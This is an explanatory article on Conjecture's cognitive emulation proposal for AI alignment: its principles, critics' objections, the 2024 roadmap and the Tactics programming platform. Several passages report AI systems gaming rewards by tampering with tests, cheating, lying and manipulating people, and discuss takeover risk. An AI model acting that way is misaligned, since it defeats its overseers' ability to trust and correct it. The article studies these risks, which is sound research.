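# Cognitive emulation as an approach to AI alignment

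## What is cognitive emulation, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Cognitive emulation (CoEm) is a proposal to build AI systems that solve tasks using the reasoning steps a human would use. The London company Conjecture published it in February 2023, hoping that people could understand such systems well enough to predict their abilities and keep those abilities within the human range. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, who co-founded and led Conjecture, announced that the company was winding down.

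Leahy and Gabriel Alfour illustrate the idea with chess in *Cognitive Emulation*, the Conjecture post that introduced it. They want systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but for other reasons. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on rules that its engineers wrote and could read. It would not count as a CoEm, though, because it won by examining many millions of positions a second, which no person can do. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, became far stronger by playing against itself. It would not count either, because its method sits in a neural network whose inner workings its makers never specified.

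### How language models acquire their abilities

Conjecture proposed CoEm as an alternative to the way companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

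The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network a passage and computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20, the penalty is about 1.61. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the penalty, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. After some rounds, the network might give "Paris" a probability of 0.25, for a penalty of about 1.39. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually then train the network further on examples of good answers, and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

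Engineers call this end-to-end training because a single network turns the input into the final output, and no human designs the steps in between. The developers choose the shape of the network, the data and the penalty, but they do not write procedures for adding numbers, translating Portuguese or flattering a user. If such a procedure lowers the penalty, gradient descent may build it into the weights, and the developers may not learn of it until someone happens to ask a question that reveals it.

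So developers find out what a model can do after they have trained it. They can forecast fairly well how the average penalty falls as they add computing power. The relation is close to a power law, in which the part of the penalty that more training can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is the amount of computation and *b* is a small constant that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. But the average doesn't show which abilities a model has gained, because it may fall by the same small amount whether or not the model has just learned to write working computer code. Conjecture's example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. People discovered many of its abilities, and some failures that nobody could explain, long after it had gone into use.

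Leahy and Alfour overstate the point when they write that the prevailing method comes with no understanding at all of what it creates. Researchers have traced some of the mechanisms inside trained networks, and Conjecture's first research programme included work of that kind. But nobody understands these networks well enough to write down, before training, what the finished model will and won't be able to do, and that weaker claim is enough to support their argument.

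Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how. This opaque computation includes most of modern machine learning and, as Leahy and Alfour acknowledge, much of human intuition. They therefore accept that a system may have some opaque parts, but ask builders to use as few as possible and to record where each one is and why it is there.

### The alignment problem

Opacity would matter less if training reliably produced systems that do what their developers intend. The alignment problem is how to achieve this, especially for systems more capable than the people supervising them. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and what they measure can differ from what they intend. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can learn either to write correct code or to tamper with the tests. Either behavior raises the score, so training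 reinforces whichever one the model used.

This worry is no longer hypothetical. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He says that when developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and that none of the available remedies is reliable yet. He helped invent one of the main remedies, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate is a personal judgement that nobody could check, but the observations about cheating do not depend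 on it.

An engineer who suspects tampering in an ordinary program can search for the line of code responsible, but a trained network's behavior is encoded in weights rather than lines of code. One response is to develop tools for reading the weights, and another is to train the network more carefully. Conjecture proposed building a different kind of system, with less computation that nobody has interpreted.

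Conjecture described its goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. A bounded system is one whose abilities people can predict in advance and keep below a chosen limit. Such a system would need to follow a careful user's directions and have no abilities that the user doesn't know about. It would not need a correct grasp of what is good for humanity, and Leahy and Alfour say that nobody should leave a CoEm unsupervised to look after humanity's interests. They hoped that people could use these systems to speed up research on the full alignment problem, including how to align AI far beyond human ability. CoEm was meant to be an intermediate stage that would get the world through the dangerous period before anyone deployed an AGI.

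A bounded and obedient system would still obey people who want to do harm. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023), a shorter and more commercial account, describes success as a move from misalignment risk to misuse risk. The original post concedes more bluntly that a malicious or negligent user could still wreck everything, and that the proposal only makes it possible for things not to go wrong. Even a perfect CoEm would therefore leave laws and institutions to decide who may use it and for what.

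### Conjecture and the post of February 2023

Leahy, Sid Black and Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022. The founders and many of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that had built some of the first openly available large language models. In its announcement of 8 April, Conjecture (2022) described itself as a for-profit company, funded by venture capital and controlled by its founders, that would expand research on alignment. Its investors included the founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

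The company's founders accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that neural networks keep gaining abilities as developers make them larger and give them more data and computing power. They thought the first AGI would likely come from modern machine learning, so the company's first research was about those systems. Part of it treated language models as simulators of the processes that produce text, and part was on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts.

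Less than a year later, on 25 February 2023, the company announced CoEm as its new primary safety proposal. The post, by Leahy and Alfour, appeared on the company's page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research is first published. They did not retract the forecast about machine learning. They now regarded the race to build ever more general and powerful networks as dangerous in itself. They proposed to leave that race and build AI from simpler parts that people understand.

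They mostly declined to say how they would do so. Conjecture wrote that it would not share much technical detail for the time being, because most other developers were racing towards the most powerful systems they could build. This fitted Conjecture's policy since its first announcement, which was to publish nothing by default and to review each exception for dangerous information. It also left outsiders with very little to test. One reader who replied to the CoEm post called it a set of desiderata and not a research agenda, and another asked for a single concrete line of research that the company was pursuing. The complaint is fair for the February post, in which Leahy and Alfour describe the properties a CoEm should have and why they want them, but give no design. Conjecture published somewhat more about its methods later in 2023 and in 2024.

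### What a cognitive emulation copies

Conjecture's July introduction defines a cognitive emulation most briefly, as an AI that performs a task using the same reasoning a person would. Three other ideas loosely fit this definition and can be confused with cognitive emulation.

One of them is whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular physical brain. In principle, technicians would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a model of its neurons and connections on a computer. People call the result an upload or, following the economist Robin Hanson, an "em". Conjecture rejects this approach and distinguishes "logical" from physical emulation. Someone multiplying 47 by 6 in their head might take 40 times 6 to get 240, then 7 times 6 to get 42, and add the two for 282. A physical emulation would reproduce the firing of the neurons involved. A logical emulation would reproduce the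 three steps, whether with a neural network or a few lines of ordinary code. Leahy and Alfour think logical emulation is closer to what "emulation" means in computing, where an emulator lets a modern laptop run an old console's games without copying the console's circuits.

Leahy and Alfour set two conditions for a component. Its outputs and effects must be those that the human reasoning would have produced, and it must not "leak", which means having an effect that its stated description does not account for. A part labelled "multiply by 6" would leak if it gave different answers when the word "exam" stood nearby, even if its arithmetic was otherwise good. They draw a comparison with the programming language Rust, which by default protects programmers from a class of memory errors. Programmers who want to step outside the protection have to mark that code with the keyword "unsafe", so that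 readers know where the guarantee stops. Leahy and Alfour want the opaque parts of a CoEm marked in a similar way.

The two kinds of emulation also differ in why people might trust them. Some people who worry about AI, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, regard uploads as a comparatively safe route to powerful AI. If the scan is faithful, the upload will behave as the scanned person would, and we may have good reason to trust that person. But nobody can read the upload's simulated neurons, so trust in it depends entirely on how technicians made it. Conjecture wants the finished system to be understandable, so that people can trust it because they have examined it. Trust in a CoEm would therefore be unjustified if the account of how it works turned out to be incomplete, while trust in an upload would be unjustified if the scan was poor or the person was a bad choice.

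CoEm is also distinct from AI modelled on brain circuitry. Researchers working between neuroscience and machine learning design networks whose parts and connections resemble those of a brain, without copying any individual's. One commenter on the post, who had studied neuroscience, took CoEm to be a strategy of this sort and saw advantages in it because builders would know the function of each module, could turn its activity up or down, and could apply the tools that neuroscientists already use on mammalian brains. Those may be good reasons to build such networks, but Conjecture does not give them, and its argument does not depend on resemblance to a brain. Knowing that a module handles memory does not explain how it arrives at a particular answer, so a brain-like network could have a sensible layout and still be opaque inside every module. It would also lack the upload's advantage of reproducing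 the behaviour of a trusted person.

A cognitive emulation system is most easily confused today with a language model that imitates human text. Such a model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and when someone asks it to reason aloud, it writes much as a thoughtful person might. That is not enough to meet Conjecture's definition, because training rewarded the model for matching the text. Many different computations could produce the same text, and nobody can tell from the text alone which one did. Conjecture goes further and asserts that large language models use logic "entirely different from how humans think". It cites no experiment for this, but its argument doesn't depend on the claim.

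A CoEm could still include language models. Conjecture planned to use them sparingly, each trained for a specific and predictable task, inside a larger structure that people had designed. People would set the steps from question to answer and use models for particular steps, whereas in an ordinary chatbot the model determines the steps itself.

### Forerunners

Conjecture saw its contribution as taking existing ideas seriously and combining them, and did not claim to have invented them. Leahy and Alfour credit without reservation Chris Olah, who pioneered the close study of what individual parts of trained neural networks compute, and Ought, a non-profit research laboratory that tried to break hard reasoning tasks into small pieces that people or machines could handle separately. They credit others "to a certain degree": John Wentworth, an independent researcher who asks whether different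 minds would arrive at the same basic concepts; Christiano, who had proposed training an AI by having a person split hard questions into easier ones and hand these to copies of the AI; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky, which worked on the mathematical theory of reasoning agents. Leahy and Alfour do not say which ideas they took from whom.

Readers of the post soon compared CoEm to older approaches. One pointed to cognitive architectures such as OpenCog, a long-running project to build general intelligence out of many cooperating components. Another thought CoEm resembled the AI that researchers had tried to build before deep learning. In his view, that approach had not worked at all, and AI began to work only after the field gave it up and turned to opaque networks.

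## Why would human-like reasoning make an AI system safer?

Before deep learning, researchers built AI from hand-designed parts mainly because they expected this approach to work. Leahy and Alfour wanted to return to such parts to make AI safer. Laws, professions and safety procedures have developed around human abilities and mistakes, which people know from long experience. An AI that reasoned as people do, and could do no more than people can, might fit into them. Conjecture's February post gives five principles for building such an AI.

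### The five principles

Builders should copy the logic of human thought without copying the physical workings of the brain. They would have to describe a piece of reasoning before building it, such as how a doctor narrows down a list of possible diagnoses, and then show that the finished component matches the description. The description is the hard part, because if the doctor also relies on a hunch that nobody wrote down, the component will lack it. If the builders train a network on the doctor's past decisions to capture the hunch, they no longer know exactly what the network has learned.

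Builders of a cognitive emulation (CoEm) should use as little opaque computation as they can and keep a record of what remains. Leahy and Alfour complain that mainstream developers give their systems new abilities by making them more opaque, whereas a CoEm builder would have to understand something before adding an ability.

The comparison with Rust's "unsafe" keyword refers to this record. If 300 of a Rust program's 100,000 lines are in "unsafe" blocks, a reviewer looking for memory errors knows to start with those 300. A reviewer of a CoEm would likewise start with the marked networks.

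The comparison makes CoEm look safer than it is, for two reasons. First, Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a machine can run, rejects any unsafe operation that isn't marked with the keyword, whereas nobody has a tool that reliably finds an unmarked leak in a language model. Second, even in Rust, a mistake inside an unsafe block can corrupt memory that the safe code uses, so that the program fails somewhere else. Marking the opaque parts of a CoEm system would likewise show people where to look for errors, but it wouldn't stop those errors from spreading. A language model marked "opaque: summarises letters" could pass a misleading summary to ten steps that everybody understands, and all ten would then work correctly on false information.

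The third principle is to predict, track and bound what the system can do. Leahy and Alfour worry that if developers learn what a model can do only after training it, they could go from building harmless models to building dangerous ones without noticing. A CoEm builder would have to correctly predict what each new version will be able to do.

A cognitive emulation should stay in the human regime, the range of abilities and failures that people know from one another. Leahy and Alfour want systems "as safe as humans, for the same reasons", and they point out that laws and regulations assume human limits. Fraud law, for example, works as well as it does partly because a fraudster has to sleep, can call only so many victims a day and wants to avoid prison. Builders therefore have to reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths, so that the system fails in ways people have seen before.

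Leahy and Alfour propose a litmus test for whether someone is building a CoEm or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI". If CoEms replace the people in any scheme, the scheme should not break, and its behaviour should not change drastically.

A CoEm that is as careful as a person could still fail this test. Suppose a firm has one clerk prepare each payment and a second clerk approve it, and each clerk overlooks one forged invoice in 20. If they make their mistakes independently, one forgery in 400 gets past both of them. Now replace them with two copies of a CoEm that is exactly as careful as a clerk. The copies will tend to overlook the same forgeries, so up to one in 20 may get through, 20 times as many as before. A builder who ran the test on this scheme would discover the problem, which is a good reason to run it. But Leahy and Alfour don't say how much change counts as drastic, and nobody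 can test every scheme that involves people.

The last principle is that people should be able to point the system at new tasks and correct it. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, redirection or shutdown by the people in charge. Leahy and Alfour say humans are only "sorta, kinda, sometimes, corrigible-ish". But employers can pay workers to do many kinds of job, and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, put huge effort into lowering an arbitrary number. Leahy and Alfour expect that a system with human-like cognition would be similarly flexible without much extra work, and that builders could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. Builders would then need to separate the reasoning from whatever motivates it in people, and let the user supply the goal.

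Three readers questioned this in *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, posted on LessWrong on 9 March 2023. They argued that when people seem to take on a new goal, they have often only changed their strategy because the incentives changed, and they asked how anyone would retarget a neighbour as clever and powerful as themselves. A salesman who moves to accounts at his boss's request still wants his salary. Conjecture could reply that a CoEm wouldn't have desires of its own to protect. That may be true, but then the workers and speedrunners, who all have desires, are poor evidence.

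Leaving out emotions is also hard to reconcile with relying on human institutions. In a footnote, Leahy and Alfour list emotional, cultural and self-preservational constraints among the assumptions about people that underlie laws. A system without fear or shame would lack some of those constraints. It might still be safe if it had no goals of its own and did only what its user asked, but not for the same reasons that humans are.

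### The argument in steps

Conjecture never set out its safety case as a formal argument. The two posts of 2023 and Leahy's interviews of the same year support roughly the following version. The first four premises are meant to show that accidents become bounded:

1. Builders can make useful systems out of human reasoning steps, with few opaque parts. *Leahy argues for this in an interview.*
2. If the components don't leak and the builders have marked every opaque part, people can predict what the whole system will be able to do. *Conjecture assumes this.*
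3. People who can predict a system's abilities can keep them within the human range. *Conjecture makes this part of the definition of a CoEm.*
4. Laws, institutions and ordinary caution can cope with failures of the kind that humans produce. *Conjecture argues for this from experience.*

**First conclusion:** a careful user may get wrong answers and bad plans from a CoEm, but not a sudden catastrophe.

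The remaining premises connect bounded systems to the larger problem of aligning AI that is more capable than people:

5. A system within the human range can do a great deal of research when people direct it. *Conjecture asserts this with little argument.*
6. Research of that kind is enough to work out how to align much stronger systems. *Conjecture assumes this.*
7. The owners keep the system secure and use it carefully, and nobody else deploys a dangerous AGI first. *Leahy states this as a condition and does not claim that it will hold.*

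**Second conclusion:** people can use bounded systems to speed up the research needed to align stronger ones, and finish it in time.

### How well Conjecture supports the premises

Leahy gave his fullest defence of the idea that such systems are possible in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. He imagined a user who can't write code asking an AI for a program. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would provide code with no guarantee about what it did. A finished CoEm would also provide a "causal reasoning trace", a record of the decisions that led to the program and the evidence for them. The user could select any decision and ask why the system made it, and keep asking until the answer was a cited fact or a step of logic. GPT-4 can explain its code too, but nothing ensures that its explanation matches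 what it actually computed. Leahy pointed out that if the user deletes the explanation and asks again, GPT-4 may give a completely different one.

Leahy thinks such a trace is possible because human engineering already produces one. He said that he didn't fully know how his computer worked, but that an unbroken chain of human reasoning explained it. An engineer at Apple could take him through the processor's design, and he could learn the physics of transistors from a textbook. Many thousands of people had to explain their work to one another to make the machine, so humans must have been able to understand every step.

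This is a good argument that reasoning people can follow is enough to produce something as complicated as a laptop, but it doesn't show that anyone can write that reasoning down in a form a machine could carry out. Greenberg objected that scientists often reach an idea by intuition and find the reasons later, when they have to defend it. Leahy largely agreed, and said that language models could supply most of the intuition. That puts opaque computation back into the part of the system that generates ideas.

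The premise about prediction is weaker. A trace explains what a system did, but people also need to know what it could do next. The readers who wrote in March 2023 drew a comparison to neuroscience, where scientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain could do at 30. One of the readers, Charlotte, added that people and advanced AIs can both in principle carry out any computation. She therefore thought it more informative to ask whether a system can finish a task in a reasonable time with few enough errors than whether it has the ability at all. She also thought it is about as hard to predict how errors fall with experience for a readable system as for an opaque one.

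Builders could understand every step a system takes and still see it go from usually failing to usually succeeding after a small improvement in each step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the system must get all of them right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of finishing the task is *p*^100, which is about 37% at *p* = 0.99 and about 90% at *p* = 0.999. To predict this change, the builders would have to know the error rates precisely, as well as what each step was for. A reader of the February post made the more general point that an AI does not become interpretable or controllable just because it has many components, and that builders have to demonstrate those properties for a particular design.

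Conjecture's support for the premise that CoEms would stay within human limits rests on a definition. Leahy and Alfour write that CoEms are understandable enough to keep at human level "by the definition of the paradigm", so a system that turned out to have unexpected abilities was never a CoEm. The definition can't be wrong, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can build a system that satisfies it. Another reader asked whether keeping intelligent systems bounded wasn't itself a large unsolved part of the alignment problem. It is, and Conjecture has to show through engineering that it can be done.

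The appeal to human institutions has better support. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, which another LessWrong reader posted on 24 April 2023, argues that nobody can prove that an individual human or a large neural network is safe, but people know far more about how humans become dangerous and how much damage they can do. One commenter asked whether Conjecture would first need to understand why humans have their safety properties. It might not need to if a CoEm copied people completely, but Leahy and Alfour intend to leave out a good deal of human psychology, so they do need to know which parts keep people safe.

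Leahy and Alfour wrote that people know a lot about building systems that are broadly beneficial and safe when the abilities involved are human-level. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that nobody seems to know how to build a corporation whose leaders won't race to develop dangerous AI, and that organisations devoted to AI safety had joined the race. Someone else answered that food and medicine are at least much safer than they were in Victorian times. Both points are right. The first conclusion still holds, because it requires only that human-scale failures are usually recoverable. Wei Dai's objection weakens the second conclusion more, because that conclusion depends on companies and governments using a very powerful tool responsibly.

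Conjecture says least about why bounded systems would be enough to solve alignment. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm should let one person work like a thousand human-level AIs, not give anyone an AI a thousand times smarter than a human. He said a CoEm should not be able to invent a technology that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, could not have invented. The same limit applies to alignment research, so if solving alignment takes an idea that no human could have, a CoEm won't find it. One reader also doubted that any system could help much without already being dangerous. Conjecture is betting that the problem needs more human thinking rather than a better kind of thinking. That isn't unreasonable, since few people had worked on alignment by 2023, but neither Leahy nor Alfour gives evidence for it.

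### What Conjecture concedes

Leahy and Alfour deny that humans are "inherently aligned". They don't expect human thinking to hold up through 100,000 years of repeated self-improvement, to use their example. They claim only that people know roughly where human thinking works acceptably and how bad things get when it doesn't.

In his interview with Greenberg, Leahy distinguished a bounded system, such as a CoEm, from an aligned one, which he defined as a system that does what its user wants even when the user makes a mistake. He said that a CoEm asked to shoot its user in the foot "takes off the whole leg," while an aligned system would refuse and bring the user flowers.

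The February post warns against leaving a CoEm unsupervised, and by June Leahy had gone further and said that a CoEm is not an agent. In AI research, an agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. He described a CoEm as closer to an extension of the user's brain, with no personality or emotions, and said the user supplies the intentions. This matters more for safety than the limit on its intelligence. Earlier in the same interview, Leahy had said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. By his own account, then, human-level ability in large amounts is dangerous, so the safety of a thousand-fold CoEm has to come from its lack of goals and from the person using it.

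Leahy expected people to find simple ways to break the safety guarantees of a CoEm, or of any comparable system, and he expected that breaking them would often make the system more powerful. His example was AutoGPT, a 2023 program that runs a language model in a loop so that it generates and carries out its own tasks. If someone put a CoEm in such a loop and told it to build advanced nanotechnology, he said, "you die". In April he had said on another podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), that he expected people could make a CoEm superhuman just by changing some variables, and that the case for its safety would then fail.

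### From misalignment to misuse

In July 2023, Conjecture promised that cognitive emulation would shift the risk from misalignment, where a system does something harmful that nobody asked for, to misuse, where it does so because somebody asked. Conjecture reasoned that developers would always have a clear overview of a system's abilities while they built it, and that users would have guarantees about what it was going to do and why, along with a chance to step in. On this reasoning, any harm the system then caused would result from a person's decision.

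Shifting risk from misalignment to misuse would be real progress, because people can license, supervise, sue and imprison other people, and none of that works on a neural network with an unexpected goal. But the two categories leave out users who mean no harm and give careless instructions. Leahy's nanotechnology example could easily be such a case, in which a user asks for something that sounds useful, removes a limit to get it, and causes a disaster nobody wanted. Most people would call that an accident, but Conjecture's scheme counts it as misuse because the user ignored the instructions for using the system. Some of the shift from misalignment to misuse therefore comes from classifying such cases differently.

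The July guarantees also sound stronger than what Leahy promised in June, when he described safe use as following a 200-page manual of things not to do. The two accounts are compatible if the guarantees cover an unmodified system used carefully. They would not cover a stolen copy. Leahy accepted this, and said such systems would need the security that governments give their most sensitive secrets. He expected that if one leaked onto the internet, people would strip out the safety measures and everyone would die.

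Readers of the February post wondered why Conjecture would keep its methods secret if they were methods for controlling AI. Leahy fears leaks because, he says, anyone who knows how to build a bounded system already knows most of what they need to build an unbounded one.

### A wish or a research agenda?

In the bluntest criticism of the February post, a reader wrote that if "make non-magical, humanlike systems" were something people could simply go and do, there wouldn't be much of an alignment problem. He said the post "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda," unless Conjecture had a secret method.

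*Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, posted in March, turned this complaint into specific requests. The three readers asked which building blocks a CoEm would use and requested examples of past work that had produced powerful systems humans could understand. They also asked what an experiment in the programme would look like, which Garrett Baker had already asked under the original post. They thought the part about reducing opaque computation was the most important, and noted that Conjecture had hardly explained it. Finally, they asked how many of the company's researchers would work on CoEm, and whether the plan depended on governments banning everyone else from training opaque systems.

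The reader who responded in April had heard Leahy's interview with the Future of Life Institute and was uneasy about how he meant to use the system. Leahy had named "running a company" as one possible task, and the reader couldn't see how anyone would make a CoEm safer than an opaque model at such an open-ended job. Leahy had also talked about giving everybody whatever they wanted in return for a promise not to build AGI, and about working so closely with national governments that Conjecture would in effect merge with them. The reader objected that if the company kept its system locked away, outsiders would have to take its safety on trust, as they do with the models of OpenAI and others. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* ends by asking whether Conjecture was "just another horse entering the race".

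Leahy answered some of this in his June interview. He explained what a user would get from a CoEm that a chatbot can't provide, why he thought such a system was possible, and what its owners would do with it. He said he wanted governments to stop the race towards AGI, but not whether CoEm could succeed without that. He named no experiment and no component that Conjecture had built and shown to be free of leaks, so the critics' central complaint still stood in the summer of 2023. The idea of a leak and the substitution test could each have become the basis of a research programme, since both describe ways a system can fail, but someone would first have had to work out how to measure them.

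Someone writing for Conjecture replied to the March questions, saying that the company was collecting questions from the community and planned to publish a post answering them within a couple of weeks. Another reader later asked whether it still planned to do so, and nobody had replied by August 2026.

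## How would one build a cognitive emulation?

In March 2023, readers asked Conjecture for building blocks and experiments, and the company partly answered them over the next two years. In July 2023 it listed the parts of a CoEm and the practices its builders would avoid. Leahy claimed success with some of those parts in February 2024, and that December he and Alfour published a five-phase roadmap. Conjecture also released a programming platform called Tactics, which let outsiders read some working code for the first time.

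### The architecture of 2023

Conjecture planned to build "libraries of human-level AI macros". In office software, a macro is a series of steps that a user can run with one command. Each of Conjecture's macros would do a piece of mental work that a person could do, such as pulling the deadlines out of a contract. Ordinary code would do as much of this work as possible, and Conjecture would train efficient models for the rest. Users could read the finished workflow and change how it solved the problem.

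Conjecture ruled out four common practices. It would not depend on the most intelligent model available, release autonomous agents or swarms of them, or give a whole task to one large network if it could split the reasoning into steps and build a narrow module for each. It also would not train "end-to-end policies". A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. When gradient descent produces the whole rule, nobody has chosen the goals that come with it. For example, a customer-service system rewarded when complaints fall might learn to make complaining unpleasant. In Conjecture's design, separate modules would classify the complaint, look up the order and draft a reply, and an employee could inspect each module's output.

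Conjecture wanted, instead of autonomous agents, a "meta-system" in which a person and software together could reliably build a new module for any task at human level. Most of the difficulty is in building new modules. A library of 500 macros covers only the tasks somebody has already thought of, so generality has to come from the process that makes new ones. The library grows slowly if a person designs each module, but if a language model designs them, the builders need to know what that model can do, which is the problem they started with. Conjecture didn't explain how the person and the software would divide the work.

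In *2 Years*, a post for Conjecture's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) named three methods for making the modules: finetuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task; synthetic data, which are examples that a computer generates; and scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around a model that prepares its input and handles its output. Leahy wrote that new versions of these methods let Conjecture's systems perform basic building blocks "with perfect accuracy", and that a CoEm able to do a task once could do it any number of times without fault.

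Leahy gave no list of tasks, no error counts and no models that anyone could test. No test could support a claim that strong. If a module makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and those trials provide little evidence about other kinds of input. He also mentioned the company's first enterprise customers but didn't name them.

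### The roadmap of December 2024

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) treats AI as a software problem. Leahy and Alfour retell a former employee's story about Oracle's database, which has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, so engineers must run millions of tests after every change. They think AI developers are worse off because they can't test small parts of their systems separately, as Oracle's engineers can. They propose "cognitive software", which would carry out instructions that a manager could write on a sheet of paper for an intern but that programmers can't express in conventional code.

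The roadmap, which Conjecture also posted on LessWrong, has the subtitle *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. The five phases had reached very different stages by then:

| Phase | Aim | Status in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make programs that call language models easy to write and run | Tactics was open to alpha testers |
| 2. Language design | Build a programming language around those calls | An early version of the language, CTAC, was available on Tactics |
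| 3. Horizontal scaling | Combine many programs of similar difficulty and keep the whole manageable | The company reported debugging tools that it had not released |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Give a model harder skills and know what it has learned | The company claimed "significant progress", published no results and called the research highly speculative |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that follow human thinking | The company reported "a fair amount of work" and published none of it |

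The phases overlapped, and Leahy and Alfour expected the plan to change. Leahy told one reader he was most confident in the first three phases.

### Tactics

Conjecture uses the word "tactic" for a short, reusable program that mixes ordinary code with calls to a language model. The programmer writes `$do` followed by an instruction in English. The platform sends the instruction to a model and returns the reply as a value that the rest of the program can use. It also provides a database, user accounts and a web address where other programs can call the tactic. Much of this is basic infrastructure, but Conjecture had found that poor infrastructure slowed its researchers more than a lack of ideas did.

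*Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* (Alfour, 2024) shows the code for a game in which players combine words, so that water and flame might make steam. Ordinary code checks that the player has discovered both words, then searches the database for an earlier answer to the same pair. If it finds none, the program calls a model and tells it to reply with the first word that comes to mind. The model call is the only opaque step, and anyone who reads the program can see where it happens.

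Readers can also find mistakes in the rest of the program. If the player lacks the second word, the error message shows the first. When the program saves a new combination, it saves a variable called `output` that the printed code never sets. It also stores "fire/water" and "water/fire" as different pairs, so the same two words can give two results. A programmer could fix all three in a few minutes. But reading the program wouldn't explain why the model returned "dust" rather than "sand" when Alfour combined earth and wind.

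A second example shows how ordinary code can limit what a model does. *Build a Simple Game with Tactics!* (Edwards, 2024) describes a game in which the player has three lives and guesses animals from facts about them. The program is a state machine, so it is always in one of a few named states, such as waiting for a guess or judging one, and the code determines which state can come next. A model picks the animal, writes the fact and judges whether the guess is close enough. Whatever the model outputs when judging the guess, the player either gains one point or loses one life, because the code allows no other result.

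This limits the model's effects without requiring anybody to understand the model, but it doesn't make the judgement correct. Edwards's code looks for the exact reply "yes", so if the model answered "Yes" with a capital letter, the player would lose a life. He recommends a schema, a template that restricts the form of the reply. Another programming language with built-in model calls, documented by Jaseci, automates this kind of check. If a programmer asks for a whole number and the model returns the text "5", the software converts it. If a structured reply is empty or unreadable, the software calls the model again, and it raises an error if that doesn't help. These checks ensure that the program gets the right type of value, but the value can still be wrong.

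The games Conjecture published had the structure of a CoEm but none of the purpose-trained modules in the 2023 design. By default, they used Llama 3, Meta's general-purpose language model.

### A language for cognitive programs

CTAC, short for Cognitive TACtics, takes its name and much of its inspiration from Ltac, a language for directing the theorem prover Coq. A theorem prover is a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks that each step is valid. To prove that *n* + 0 = *n* for every whole number *n*, a user might start with the tactic `induction`. Coq then replaces the goal with two smaller ones, proving the statement for 0 and proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The proof state is the list of remaining goals, with the assumptions available for each.

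Peano Lab's *When tactics become a language* gives a compact definition of a tactic, taken from a proof system written in Python:

Tactic = (proof state, text) → a new proof state, or an error

The text contains details such as which variable to use. Because every tactic has this form, users can combine small tactics into larger ones, for example by running two in sequence or by trying one and falling back on another. A tactic either completes or reports an error.

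Conjecture especially admired Ltac's keyword `try`, which it described as running a tactic and, if the tactic fails, restoring the entire proof state and trying again. (In Coq itself, `try` doesn't repeat the failed tactic, and the proof continues from the restored state.) In most programming languages, the user would have to save and restore everything by hand. Something similar would be useful in a cognitive program. If a research assistant misread a question and spent six steps on the wrong topic, it could return to the point before the misreading, and its mistaken notes wouldn't influence the next attempt.

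The comparison with Coq is less encouraging for detecting failure. A Coq tactic that fails raises an error, but a language model usually returns fluent text whether or not it has succeeded, so someone has to write a test for success. Coq also checks the finished proof with a small, trusted part of its code called the kernel, so a bad tactic can waste time but can't prove a false theorem. No comparable kernel exists for checking whether a summary is fair. A programming language also can't roll back some actions, such as sending an email.

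Conjecture wanted to build other patterns into CTAC, such as applying a tactic to 20 websites and merging the results by meaning, or pausing a program until a person has reviewed its recent steps. It also suggested two new keywords, `reflect` and `reify`. With `reflect`, a system would review the record of its own recent steps and write comments on them. With `reify`, it would turn such a record into a tactic. Suppose a program takes 40 steps to find the clause in a contract that lets a tenant leave early. `reflect` might produce a note that 30 of those steps were wasted on the appendices, while `reify` might produce a four-step tactic for finding such clauses, which a lawyer could read before anyone used it.

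`reify` suits CoEm's aims well because it would replace a model's improvisation with a procedure that people can inspect. But a system can distil only what is in the record, so if the model recognised the clause through an association that left no trace there, the new tactic would not include that association.

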